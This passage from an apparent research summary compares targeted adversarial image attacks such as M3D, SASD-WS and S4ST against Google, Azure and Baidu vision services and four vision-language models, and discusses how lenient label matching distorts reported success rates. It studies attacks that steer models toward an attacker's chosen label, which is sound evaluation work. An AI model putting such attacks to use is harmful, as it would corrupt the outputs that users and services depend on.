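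These rates don't form a reliable trend, because each team decided which labels were close enough to the target to count as a success. When Zhao, Chu and colleagues tested TTP and M3D, they accepted "dog" for the target "bulldog". Since 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, if the pictures came evenly from all classes, about one in eight would show a dog before any attack. M3D had its highest success rate, 61%, on that target. Across all five targets, M3D averaged 38% and TTP 12%.

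Liu, Peng and colleagues tried five other targets, or partly other ones, on three services, with 100 pictures for each target:

| Attack | Google | Azure | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM, one surrogate | 39.0% | 58.6% | 85.0% |
| SASD-WS, one surrogate | 51.0% | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| S4ST, one surrogate | 55.0% | 66.8% | 87.0% |
| S4ST, several surrogates | 86.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |

They also sent the unaltered pictures to Baidu's service, and none produced a target label, so lenient matching can't explain the high rates there. The three single-surrogate attacks differ by at most 4 points on Baidu and by up to 16 on Google. Success also varies widely by target. With SASD-WS, Google returned "street sign" or a similar label for 2% of pictures, and each of the other four targets for at least 57%.

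Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have no shared list of classes, so attacks designed for them often match image embeddings, the models' internal summaries of pictures. S4ST does not match embeddings, but its pictures also worked on four such models. When the models had to choose among six labels, they picked the target 58.2% of the time for pictures made with one surrogate and 83.8% for pictures made with several. One of the four was also tested on unaltered pictures, and it never picked the target for those.
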